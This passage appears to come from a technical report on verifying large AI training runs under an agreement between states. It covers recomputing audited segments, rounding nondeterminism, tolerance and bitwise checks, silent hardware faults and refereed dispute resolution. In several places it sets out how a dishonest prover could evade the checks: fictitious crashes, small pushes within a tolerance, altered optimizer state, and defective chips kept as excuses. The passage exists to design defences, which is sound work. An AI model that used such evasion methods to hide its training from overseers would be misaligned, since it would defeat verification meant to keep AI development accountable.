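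If the prover cut the run into units that each handle no more text than an ordinary request, each unit would still need the current state of training as input, because that state is not part of the fixed model. At 14 terabytes, the state is 3.5 million times larger than the request. Even the weights alone, at 2 bytes each, would be 500,000 times too large. The prover could compress its updates or exchange them less often, but it would have to close a gap of five or six orders of magnitude.

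Reuter and colleagues extend the claim to training algorithms that an adversary designs to pass the test. This is harder to establish than the arithmetic for current methods, because a new algorithm might need to move much less information.

The fixed model is another weak point because a company regularly replaces the model it offers, and each replacement brings in terabytes that the limit on requests does not cover. The agreement has to restrict how often this happens and require checks on where the new weights came from. Otherwise, the monitored datacenter could generate large amounts of training data for reinforcement learning while keeping every unit of work within the limits. A small hidden cluster could use that data to compute updates, and the prover could load the result back as a routine new version.

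### Crashes, changed batches and reinforcement learning

The agreement has to allow for interruptions, or the prover would violate it within hours. At the failure rate of Meta's chips, the example run would have about 500 crashes in 90 days, and nearly 40% of its segments would contain at least one. After a crash, the prover goes back to the latest recovery checkpoint, repeats the lost steps and continues to the end of the segment. The failed attempt is not part of the path between the two committed states, so the verifier can recompute the segment as usual, and the agreement needs an exception only to the time limit.

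A prover could abuse that exception by reporting fictitious crashes. With a save every six steps and 5 minutes to reload the cluster (Epoch AI's rough figure for the Llama run), each crash takes up about 9 minutes, so five hundred crashes would take up about three days. If half of them were fictitious, the prover would gain a day and a half on the full cluster, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is slightly more than Shavit lists for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022.

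Cankaya suggests agreeing on a budget for faults in the auditing equipment and treating any excess as suspicious. The same approach could apply to crashes. If 500 independent crashes were expected, chance would typically move the total by only about 22 in either direction, so 600 would be hard to explain as bad luck. But the verifier needs to know the normal failure rate, and Epoch AI notes that chip manufacturers rarely publish it. A prover that exaggerated the rate during negotiations would have spare time throughout the run.

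Sometimes a developer also goes back further on purpose, for example because the model's error has suddenly risen. The run then has two branches that start from the same committed checkpoint. The prover should keep the abandoned branch, count its compute toward the total and leave it open to challenge. If the prover could withdraw the abandoned branch's commitments, it could train a forbidden model openly and later call it a failed attempt.

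Restarts can also change the arithmetic. In Cankaya's tests, replacing a broken chip with another of the same model was harmless, as were minor firmware differences, but major updates to the math libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Meta's engineers updated drivers and other software about once a day during the Llama run, a few machines at a time. A simple rule would be to end a segment early whenever the software changes, so that each segment has only one declared configuration.

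Batch size needs a similar rule. It affects which routines the chips use and the order in which they add numbers, so the transcript should record both the total batch size and how the batch is divided among the chips. Cankaya estimates that recording the size adds one integer per pass through the model. If the prover doubles the batch size during the run, the FLOP limit automatically shortens a segment from 100 steps to 50, while if the prover reduces it, the segment reaches the step limit first.

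Reinforcement learning fits these limits least well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that first learned from sequences prepared in advance and then went through reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the updates depended on long attempts at tasks, during which the model used software tools and received scores for its results. Separate groups of machines generated the attempts, ran the tools and updated the model.

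In such a run, the amount of data per step and the time between updates vary, because an update may have to wait for slow tasks. Since the prover can commit to the data only as they appear, each commitment should cover a finished attempt, the tools' responses, the score and the step whose weights produced the attempt. The verifier can then recompute the updates from these records and separately check a sample of the attempts. The limits must count generation and training separately, because a rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token covers only training. The time limit must also allow for the slowest tasks, which leaves the prover more idle capacity to misuse than in the first stage.

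## Recomputing a segment and comparing the result

For the verifier, rerunning a segment is ordinary training. Comparing the result with the committed checkpoint is harder, because two computers can correctly run the same steps on the same data and still end with slightly different weights.

### The procedure

Call the two committed checkpoints S₀ and S₁, and the end state that the verifier computes S₁′. For segment 412 of the example run, the verifier works as follows:

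1. Open the commitment. The prover sends S₀, S₁, the batches between them and the settings, and the verifier checks them against the committed root. If they do not match, there is nothing to recompute.
2. Load the state. The verifier restores the full training state from S₀, using the declared type of chip and the declared software. It should build the program from the committed code instead of accepting a finished one from the prover. The program must have no access to S₁, or it could simply copy it.
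3. Run the committed batches. For each step from 41,100 to 41,199, the program computes Sₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, Bₜ, M), taking the batches in the committed order.
4. Compare S₁′ with S₁. The data position and random-number state have to match exactly. The weights and the optimizer state are fractions that the chips have rounded many times, so the two sides need to agree in advance on what counts as a match.

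Comparing only the weights would let a prover alter the optimizer state undetected. Adam moves each weight by an amount proportional to m/√v, where m and v are running averages of the weight's gradients and of their squares. If v is very small, a tiny change to it has a large effect on the next update. A prover could commit to correct weights and an altered v, and the next segment would still pass because the verifier would recompute it from the altered state. The procedure in *OVIG* checks the optimizer state for consistency, but its security analysis leaves out attacks aimed directly at that state.

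### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store fractions with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order of addition changes the result even though the chip follows the rules of the arithmetic both times.

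In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the sum changes by about two millionths depending on the order of addition. The two sums then round to different 16-bit values, 23.375 and 23.390625, which are about 8,000 times further apart than the original sums.

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums. A GPU, the type of chip most developers train on, splits each sum among many small processors. The order of addition depends on four things:

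- The chip type. Part of the order is fixed in the silicon. On Nvidia's A100, for example, the smallest unit adds eight products to a running total at once, as Cankaya notes. Chips also differ in their number of processors and the size of their memory caches, so software divides the work differently on each.
- The kernels, which are the programs that carry out single operations on the chip. A library may contain many kernels for matrix multiplication and choose one according to the shape of the matrices. A new version of the library may choose another.
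- The parallel layout. If several chips each hold part of a matrix, each computes part of the sum and the chips then add the parts together. Using four chips instead of two changes the grouping. Giving whole layers to different chips does not, and Cankaya got identical outputs with a model's layers on one, two or four A100s.
- The batch size. It changes the shape of the matrices, which can lead the library to choose a different kernel. In Cankaya's tests, the contents of the other texts in a batch never affected a given text's result, only their number did.

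Cankaya also ranked these influences roughly by size. The number format mattered most, followed by the program used for attention (the operation that relates each token to others in the text), then the chip model, and then batch size and layout.

### Exact repeats and agreement across hardware

Most rounding differences are not random, though they may look like noise. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, reports that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave the same bits each time.

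The exceptions in Cankaya's tests were kernels that use atomic additions, in which many processors add their results to the same number in memory in whatever order they finish. That order can depend on memory delays or the chip's temperature. Such kernels are a bigger problem in training, especially in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. FlashAttention-3, a program for computing attention, uses atomic additions in parts of its backward pass but also has a deterministic mode.

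A computation that repeats exactly on one type of hardware can give a different result on another. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU produced identical models, but models trained on different types drifted further apart as training went on.

A verifier can avoid differences between chip types by using the same chips as the prover. It still has to reproduce the prover's layout, and the verifier in the example has only a tenth as many chips. It would have to divide each batch into the same shares, process in ten rounds what the prover's cluster processed at once, and add up the gradients in the order the prover's network added them, so the transcript has to record that order.

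### Accepting a small difference

If the verifier cannot reproduce the bits, it can accept any result within a tolerance. A common measure is the distance between the two end states relative to how far the weights moved:

e = ‖W₁′ − W₁‖ / ‖W₁′ − W₀‖

W₀ and W₁ are the committed weights at the start and end of the segment, and W₁′ denotes the recomputed end weights. The bars denote ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The ratio comes from Nguyen and colleagues' check in the example audit. The segment passes if e is at most the tolerance, τ.

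Dividing by the distance moved makes segments easier to compare. Weights move quickly in some parts of training and slowly in others, so a fixed threshold loose enough for the fast parts would let a cheater deviate too far in the slow ones.

Calibrating τ requires training honestly for a while, rerunning segments of the agreed length on every type of chip the verifier might use, and recording the largest e. The tolerance is then set somewhat above that value and well below the values that known forms of cheating produce. Changing the chip, software or segment length requires a new calibration. The prover also has an incentive to make the calibration noisy. If it uses kernels with atomic additions during calibration and exact ones for the real run, the tolerance will be wider than it needs. The verifier should therefore choose the kernels for the calibration or require the same ones throughout.

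Even a small tolerance allows large changes to many weights in a large model. Suppose τ is 1% and every weight in the example model moves about equally far during a segment. Because distance is calculated from squared differences, the prover could shift one weight in 10,000, or 100 million of the model's trillion weights, by the full distance it would normally move. This would cancel or double those weights' training for that segment. The ratio e measures only the total deviation, so the verifier cannot tell whether it is spread over the whole model or concentrated in one layer.

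Small pushes can also accumulate over the run, because a cheater can push the weights the same way in every segment, whereas honest training moves them in partly different directions. If the directions of the example's 1,000 segments were unrelated, the honest run would end about 32 segment-lengths (the square root of 1,000) from its starting point. A thousand pushes, each 1% of a segment-length, would add up to 10 segment-lengths. This is an extreme case, since later training would undo some of the pushes. But recomputing more segments would not catch the cheater, because every segment would pass.

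### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su, Yao and colleagues designed *OVIG* to limit such pushes more tightly. Their verifier recomputes the segment as usual, then calculates the gradient on the same batch of data at both its own end weights and the committed end weights. If the weights differ only because of rounding, the two gradients should differ only slightly.

The verifier takes the difference for each weight, sorts the differences by size and reads off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th (the largest difference). Each percentile has its own limit, and a second set of limits applies to the differences relative to gradient size. The segment passes only if every percentile is within both limits, so a change concentrated in a few weights can make the segment fail at the top percentiles even if it hardly affects the total. To save time, the verifier can check a random sample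 of weights. For a part of the model with about 25 million weights, checking 200,000 of them cut the percentile calculation from 7.3 seconds to 0.035 seconds.

The limits come from honest training before the real run begins. The calibrator trains for a few segments, reruns them on different chips and records the largest difference for each weight. It then computes percentiles of these largest differences and triples them to get the limits used in practice. Su and colleagues used nine types of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD. They tested two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5).

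Without the safety factor of three, limits calibrated on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Differences on honest steps were largest early in training, so these limits became looser than necessary later. With the safety factor, limits calibrated on one GPU caused no false rejections on two others. Changing the data had a larger effect, as limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of segments that used general instructions.

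Su and colleagues then tampered with 200 of every 1,000 segments. They left out a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, computed in 16-bit precision while declaring 32-bit, or altered the input data, which for the language models meant changing a single token. The check caught every altered segment. In one-step segments, the differences were typically about 700 to more than 2 million times the limits.

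They also simulated an attacker who knows the limits. At each step, the attacker adds a small amount of a second gradient that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, and searches for the largest amount that still passes the check. The targets were the 100 correct answers the model was least sure of, which should be the easiest to overturn. Without the check, the attack overturned 86% of them for Qwen3-4B and all of them for BERT and ResNet. With the gradient check, it overturned none, even with segments of 2,000 steps.

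A limit on the plain distance between weights did much worse. These are the attack's success rates against it:

| Steps per segment | BERT | Qwen3-4B | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison used an absolute distance rather than the ratio e, so the rates might differ for e. But e also reduces all the weights to one number, and the results are a good reason not to rely on such a number alone.

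The gradient check may also miss some changes to the weights. Su and colleagues show that the difference between the two gradients equals the difference in weights multiplied by an average of the loss function's second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss on that batch curves. Changing the weights in a direction where the loss barely curves would therefore barely change the gradient. The prover knows the batch in advance because it follows from a public schedule, so it could search for such a direction, though the simulated attacker did not try this. Choosing the batch after the prover has committed, or also checking the distance between weights, would make the search harder.

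The tests were also much smaller than the example run. Most trained a part of Qwen3-4B with about 25 million weights, or a similar part of another model, although the false-rejection tests went up to about a billion weights. Auditing 5% of the segments added 14.3% to the compute in the main estimate, which assumed plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

### Demanding identical bits

An exact comparison has no tolerance to calibrate or exploit. The verifier hashes its own end state and checks whether the fingerprint matches the committed one. The prover doesn't have to send S₁, which in the example halves the checkpoint transfer from 28 terabytes to 14. But a failed check doesn't show whether the end states differ by a single bit or by many.

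If both sides use the same type of chip, they need deterministic kernels and a complete record of the settings to get identical bits. Researchers have tried three ways to get identical bits from different types of chip.

#### Logging rounding decisions

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed computing with more digits than the model needs and rounding after every layer. If the model uses 32-bit numbers, the trainer and the verifier both calculate in 64 bits and round the results to 32. Results from different chips differ in the last few digits, so rounding normally removes the differences. The method fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between two adjacent 32-bit numbers, because they then round to different values.

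If results are rounded to whole numbers, a prover that gets 2.4999 rounds down to 2, while a verifier that gets 2.5001 rounds up to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the prover logs that it rounded down, and the verifier rounds down too. But the verifier cannot copy every rounding direction. If the prover gets 3.0001 and the verifier gets 2.9999, both already round to 3, and copying "down" would take the verifier to 2. The prover therefore logs a direction only when its result is far enough from a whole number.

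The method gave identical models on all three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The prover took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the verifier took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues had to write their own version of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, because the standard random-number function gave varying results for long inputs even with a fixed seed.

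The main obstacle is the size of the logs. GPT-2 required about 20 megabytes of logs per step for a batch of 512 tokens, although the verifier used only a few dozen of the logged decisions at most. At the same rate per token, the example run's batches of 60 million tokens would require 2.3 terabytes per step and 230 terabytes per segment, more than 16 times the size of a checkpoint. The real figure would be higher because a larger model produces more intermediate results per token. The method would also require 32-bit arithmetic for a model that trains in 16 bits, which would lose much of the speed that developers wanted from the smaller format.

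Arun and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that rounding errors stay within the extra digits. A dishonest prover that knows which chip the verifier uses could also choose which way to round in near-halfway cases. It would still be limited to models that the declared data and settings could produce with slightly different rounding, but Srivastava and colleagues leave open exactly how much it could gain.

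#### Fixing the order of addition

In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues instead make every chip add numbers in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can still work on many entries in parallel while adding the terms within each entry one after another. Their library, RepOps, does this for matrix multiplication and applies similar rules to the other operations in Llama language models. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, which chip makers often approximate in different ways.

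RepOps requires no logs, but it reduces how much work the chips can do in parallel. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older, smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. Even a 67% slowdown would extend the example run from 90 days to 150. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at a time, so it does not yet control the order in which a cluster adds up gradients.

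#### Emulating the chip

Cankaya leaves the prover's software unchanged and has the verifier emulate the prover's chip. The emulator runs on ordinary processors and reproduces each rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. For matrix multiplication, it lines up a group of products, cuts off the digits that do not fit, and adds the rest, as the chip does. For some other functions, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU and stored the outputs in a table, which takes up 4 gigabytes for one type of exponential. The emulator also needs a catalog of the kernels that Nvidia's library uses for each matrix shape.

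For one attention block of Qwen3-4B processing 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values from the emulator matched the GPU's exactly. Cankaya also ran the model through the emulator from the input to the final layer.

All of this was inference, which means running a finished model. Training adds the backward pass and the sums across chips, and atomic additions in either would make the order of addition impossible to predict. Training also takes far more computation. Cankaya estimates that emulation needs at least ten times as many operations as the original work, and assumes that a high-end server processor sustains 16 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a thousand processors would need more than eight months to emulate one segment of the example run. For training, emulation is more likely to be useful for checking a single disputed operation than a whole segment.

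### What deterministic training costs

Making training repeat exactly on one type of chip is much easier than getting identical results from different types. Developers also have reasons besides verification to make training repeatable. For example, if a model's error suddenly rises, engineers can replay the same steps to look for the cause.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, built deterministic kernels for the pre-training, post-training and inference of its V4 models. The larger of the two has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company describes the performance overhead as "minimal" but gives no overall figure.

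Most of the nondeterminism came from the backward pass. In attention, DeepSeek replaced atomic additions with a separate buffer for each group of processors, and added the buffers in a fixed order. The models also send each token only to certain parts of the network, called experts, which may be on different chips. When several chips wrote to the same buffer, the positions of their data depended on timing. DeepSeek fixed this by setting the order of the tokens beforehand and keeping each chip's data separate. For one small matrix multiplication that it had to split, it stored the partial sums and added them in a second kernel.

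Two of DeepSeek's other choices, both about the gradients of the experts, would affect a verifier. Before the chips exchange these gradients, they round them to 16 bits using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. To get the same bits, the verifier would need the state of the random-number generator. After the exchange, each chip adds up its share locally in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did this to avoid accumulating errors, but it should also be easier for a verifier to reproduce than a sum that passes from chip to chip.

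Thinking Machines uses deterministic kernels for its interaction models, which work with continuous streams of input and output instead of taking turns, according to its *Interaction Models*. *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a technical summary of the system, gives the reported overhead of making the training program and the program that generates outputs agree bit for bit as less than 5%. This agreement covers the forward pass, in which the model processes its input, but does not by itself guarantee repeatable gradients.

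Deterministic inference was much slower until recently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34% for the SGLang inference engine, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' first version. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to make such engines give the same result for any batch size at close to their normal speed. It also cites kernels that give the same result however many chips share a matrix, which would help a verifier with a smaller cluster.

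These advances matter for reinforcement learning, where the program that generates attempts and the program that trains on them often assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Detent* lists several systems that have removed this difference. With such a system, a verifier could check the probabilities recorded for an attempt without allowing any tolerance.

Cankaya points out that if a kernel's outputs don't depend on batch size, a verifier can't use them to infer how large the batch was, and so can't use them to detect undeclared work that ran alongside the declared work. An agreement might therefore require deterministic kernels whose rounding still depends on batch size.

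Developers without custom kernels can expect a larger slowdown from deterministic training. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, which documents training software for the company's chips, describes deterministic training as a setting that is off by default, disables some optimized kernels, and slows training.

For an agreement between states, exact comparison on the same type of chip looks like the best choice. It leaves a cheater no tolerance to exploit, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that it is practical for a frontier developer. Comparison within a tolerance is a useful fallback if the verifier cannot obtain the type of chip the prover used.

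None of these experiments had an outside verifier reproduce part of a frontier training run. Srivastava and colleagues matched models with at most 117 million parameters, RepOps runs on one GPU, and Cankaya's emulator handles only inference. DeepSeek's kernels show that determinism is practical at the scale of a trillion parameters, but a verifier with a tenth of the prover's chips would have to reproduce the same sums on a different layout. It would also have to account for the prover's crashes, replaced machines and software updates.

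Hardware errors are also a bigger problem at this scale. Segment 412 occupies 11,600 chips for more than two hours, and if one chip silently miscalculates a single value that feeds into the weights, an honest prover will fail the exact comparison.

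## Finding the cause of a mismatch

Suppose the verifier has recomputed segment 412 and its end state differs from the committed one. The mismatch could have any of five causes:

- The prover cheated. It trained on other data, changed the settings or made up the end state.
- The prover's declaration was wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, describe how a failed network card can make communication software add up gradients in a different order.
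- The software has a bug. A bug that always has the same effect causes no mismatch, because the verifier runs the same code and gets the same wrong result. The trouble comes from bugs whose effects vary between runs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found one in a training program that read invalid data and then wrote outside its allotted memory.
- One of the prover's chips miscalculated.
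- The verifier made a mistake. It may have loaded the wrong library version, divided the batch differently or used a faulty chip of its own.

Rerunning the segment narrows the possibilities:

| Result of the reruns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The verifier's second run matches the committed state | An error in the verifier's first run |
| The verifier's two runs differ from each other and from the committed state | Faulty equipment, or a computation that is not deterministic |
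| The verifier's runs agree, and a rerun by the prover matches the committed state | An undeclared difference in data, code or settings, or a prover chip that fails consistently |
| The verifier's runs agree, and a rerun by the prover matches them | A one-off fault in the original run, or a false record |

The last case is the hardest to resolve, because a prover that made up the end state would also get the verifier's result if it now ran the declared training honestly.

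### Chips that miscalculate without an alarm

Hardware sometimes gives a wrong result without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that chip makers have long guarded against. At Meta's rate, the example cluster would contain about 12 faulty accelerators.

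Testing chips before deployment misses many defects. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Memory-error counters and temperature readings looked normal. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many fail only on particular operations and ranges of numbers.

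Three developers' figures give roughly similar estimates for the example run, which uses 25 million chip-hours:

- Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day Llama run to silent corruption, according to Ma and colleagues. This scales to about 7 in the example.
- Lei and colleagues monitored ByteDance training runs for 35 million chip-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, which scales to about 13.
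- In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's Gemini Team reports repeating about 0.25% of training steps on suspicion of corruption and confirming it in 6% of those repeats. The same share of the example's 100,000 steps would be 15.

Meta's figure is probably too low, because it includes only corruption that stopped the run, and only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

If 13 incidents fell in 13 different segments, 1.3% of an honest prover's segments would fail an exact comparison. The verifier's rerun of a segment takes as many chip-hours as the original, so on similar hardware it has the same 1.3% chance of an error. About half of all mismatches from faulty hardware would therefore come from the verifier's hardware, so the verifier has good reason to repeat its own work before accusing the prover.

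A hardware fault's effects can be small enough to be mistaken for rounding noise or careful cheating. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones, using deterministic software so that any difference came from the hardware. Even at the worst step on the worst machine, the faults changed the gradient by only about 5%. Over a longer period of pre-training, the models' error stayed similar while their weights drifted apart, so a normal-looking training curve does not show that the hardware worked properly.

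A prover can catch many faults before they reach a committed checkpoint. Google immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that repeating just the latest step was an effective remedy in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Meta describes a method, similar to an audit, in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps and training halts if the results differ.

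The ByteDance system checks calculations as they happen and repeats suspicious ones when the chips would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 0.86%, and Lei and colleagues know of only one faulty GPU that it missed. At that rate, a prover that returned to a clean checkpoint after every detection would expect fewer than one undetected fault in the example run. The true number could be higher, because every test may have missed some faults.

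### Searching for the first wrong step

If two parties start from the same state and end in different ones, their states must first diverge at some step. They can find this step by comparing fingerprints of their states halfway through the run. If the fingerprints match, they search the second half, and otherwise they search the first. Each comparison halves the disputed range, so a dispute over all 100,000 steps of the example run takes 17 comparisons.

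A dispute over segment 412 takes only seven, because both sides already agree on the state at step 41,100. If the computations part between states 41,163 and 41,164, the search goes like this:

| State compared | Fingerprints | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 41,150 | Same | 41,150 to 41,200 |
| 41,175 | Different | 41,150 to 41,175 |
| 41,162 | Same | 41,162 to 41,175 |
| 41,168 | Different | 41,162 to 41,168 |
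| 41,165 | Different | 41,162 to 41,165 |
| 41,163 | Same | 41,163 to 41,165 |
| 41,164 | Different | 41,163 to 41,164 |

The search requires bitwise reproducible training. If ordinary rounding made the two sides' results differ, their fingerprints would differ from the first step, and the search would end at that harmless difference.

Exchanging the fingerprints takes almost no time, but both sides have to compute them first. The verifier can hash every state during its first recomputation, which saves it another 22-hour rerun. The prover committed only to every hundredth state, so it has to rerun the segment to get the ones in between. That works if the rerun ends in the committed state. If a one-off fault in the original run caused the mismatch, the rerun will produce the same states as the verifier's, and comparing the fingerprints will show no difference.

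The prover can avoid this problem by sending a fingerprint of every state during the original run. All 100,000 fingerprints would fit in 3.2 megabytes, and the search could then find the exact step that went wrong even if the fault never recurred.

### Letting a referee decide

Once the disputed step is found, someone still has to determine which side is right. In refereed delegation, a referee with little computing power does this by recomputing only a small part of the work. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to research from 1988 onwards. Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *Verde*, where the client who ordered the training can act as referee between trainers who disagree.

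*Verde* compares many fingerprints per round, because hashes are short and each extra round causes delay. With 20 checkpoints per round, it would need four rounds to find one step in 100,000, and with 100 it would need three. But the trainers need more storage for more checkpoints. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of the weights take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 a few terabytes. In the example run, the prover already has 1,001 committed checkpoints, so two rounds are enough. The parties compare the fingerprints of those checkpoints, then rerun the first segment that differs and compare its 100 steps.

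The referee could now recompute the disputed step, but it would need the entire checkpoint and enough hardware to run the model. *Verde* therefore continues the search within the step. It treats the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update as one fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, the trainers record its type, where its inputs come from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. These records form the hash tree that commits to the step, so a trainer cannot change them once the search has reached this level.

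The referee finds the first operation on which the records differ and asks both trainers to open it. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the trainers disagree about the operation itself or how it connects to others, the referee consults the agreed model. No arithmetic is necessary.
- If they disagree about an input that comes from the starting checkpoint, each must prove that its version belongs to the committed hash tree. If the input comes from an earlier operation, the referee opens that operation's record, on which both trainers agree.
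- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee runs the operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operations in a language model can also be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

The result also helps identify the cause. Different operations suggest that the two sides ran different code, and different inputs suggest a problem with the data or the saved state. If only the output differs, the likely causes are faulty hardware, an undeclared version of a low-level program or an invented number.

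Recording every operation is too slow for ordinary training. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, hashing data only where machines communicate added 4.3% to the running time, while hashing the output of every low-level program added 684%. Recording every operation is still practical for a single disputed step, since at the higher overhead the example's 78-second step would take about 10 minutes on the full cluster.

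*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a simpler procedure for a client who suspects a commercial trainer. An auditor repeats the entire training run, saves fingerprints at the same intervals as the trainer and compares the roots of the two hash trees. If the roots differ, the auditor works down the trees to find two neighbouring checkpoints of which only the earlier matches. A judge able to do only a little training, such as one epoch, can then check the interval between them. The judge can penalize the trainer for training incorrectly or the auditor for raising a false alarm. A trainer that withholds a fingerprint past the deadline fails the audit.

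The fingerprints add only kilobytes of storage. Srivastava and colleagues measured 6 seconds to train and audit one step of VGG-11, an image classifier, on 16 images. They compare this with 22 minutes for a cryptographic proof of one step of a simplified VGG-11.

In both schemes, a second party repeats all of the training, which at least doubles the compute. *Verde Verification System In Production*, by Gensyn, which developed *Verde*, describes a variant that uses less compute because the second party repeats only one randomly chosen interval between committed checkpoints. This is essentially the audit of segment 412, with the verifier as the second trainer.

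### At least one honest party

*Verde* guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their results, which will be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that at least one of several auditors is honest. Even honest parties can fail if they share a fault, so Arun and colleagues warn against choosing trainers that all rely on the same data center.

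*Refereed Learning* has the parties compete in a game that only one of them can win, instead of assuming honesty. Rival states are in a similar position, since each would gain from exposing the other's false claim. But a verifier that wants to expose a violation may also be tempted to invent one, and other countries cannot tell from the mismatch alone which side is lying.

Reducing the dispute to one operation makes it easier for outsiders to check. Each side, and a third country if they agree on one, could recompute the operation on its own machines. With Cankaya's emulator, they could use ordinary processors from different suppliers. The operation's inputs would still need protection because they may contain part of the model or its data.

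### Telling a fault from a violation

A referee can show that the prover committed a wrong result, but not whether the prover did so on purpose. Cankaya notes that the same mismatch could come from attempted evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. Forgiving every anomaly would give cheaters an excuse, while treating each one as a violation would wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

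The pattern of wrong values can help identify the cause. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single unit of a GPU, where the errors mostly came in groups of four at regular intervals. Another incident was a single flipped bit in memory. Training on undeclared data would instead change gradients across the cluster. If the prover can still supply the wrong output, the verifier can insert it into its own run and continue to the end of the segment. If an isolated fault was the cause, this run should reproduce the whole mismatch. A small, deliberate change could also pass this test, but a cheater who needed to alter the model at many steps would have to explain many such faults.

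A faulty chip can pass a retest because its errors may be intermittent. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPUs, but the time between recurrences ranged from seconds to days. One faulty GPU spoiled only one of 50 identical runs of a small language model. Some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues found failed every time they repeated the original work, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. Close monitoring can also make a fault harder to detect, as the error rates of two GPUs fell when the researchers recorded their calculations in detail.

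A faulty chip may still pass the retest. If the chip fails, that doesn't clear the prover, because a cheater could keep a defective chip in the cluster as an excuse. The transcript should record which chip did which work, and the prover should set the suspect chip aside before anyone repairs or restarts it. ByteDance restarted one faulty GPU, which then passed every test but failed again a month later.

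Repeating the disputed work on independent hardware gives stronger evidence. When two of ByteDance's test groups disagree and there is no majority, its engineers run the same work on a third group of healthy machines. This method fails only if several groups make the same error, which is unlikely when their defects are independent. Two states could do the same with machines from separate supply chains. Agreement among those machines would establish the right answer but wouldn't explain why the prover's answer was wrong.

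#### How much failure to allow

An agreement could allow a set number of mismatches that faulty hardware might explain. Suppose the verifier draws ten segments and 1.3% of an honest prover's segments contain a fault. The prover would have a 12% chance of at least one mismatch but only a 0.7% chance of two or more, so allowing one mismatch per audit would protect nearly all honest provers.

Automatically forgiving one mismatch would also help cheaters. A prover that falsified 10% of its segments would escape detection with probability 0.35 if the verifier forgave no mismatches, and with probability 0.74 if it automatically forgave one. The verifier should therefore forgive only mismatches that remain unexplained after an investigation.

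The verifier could allow fewer unresolved mismatches if the prover had to look for faults during training. If the prover's fault-detection system performed as well as ByteDance's, fewer than 1% of ten-segment audits would hit an undetected fault, so one unresolved mismatch over several training runs might be a reasonable limit. The prover should report each fault when it finds it, before it knows which segments the verifier will draw, so that it cannot invent a fault to explain a failed audit.

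#### Revealing more at each stage

Before the two sides rely on the equipment, Cankaya wants them to test it, so that they know what false alarms typically look like. The details of the agreed series of disclosures are still open, and Cankaya asks what could carry over from the verification of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the example run, the stages might be:

1. The verifier reruns the segment on separate machines. The prover reveals nothing new.
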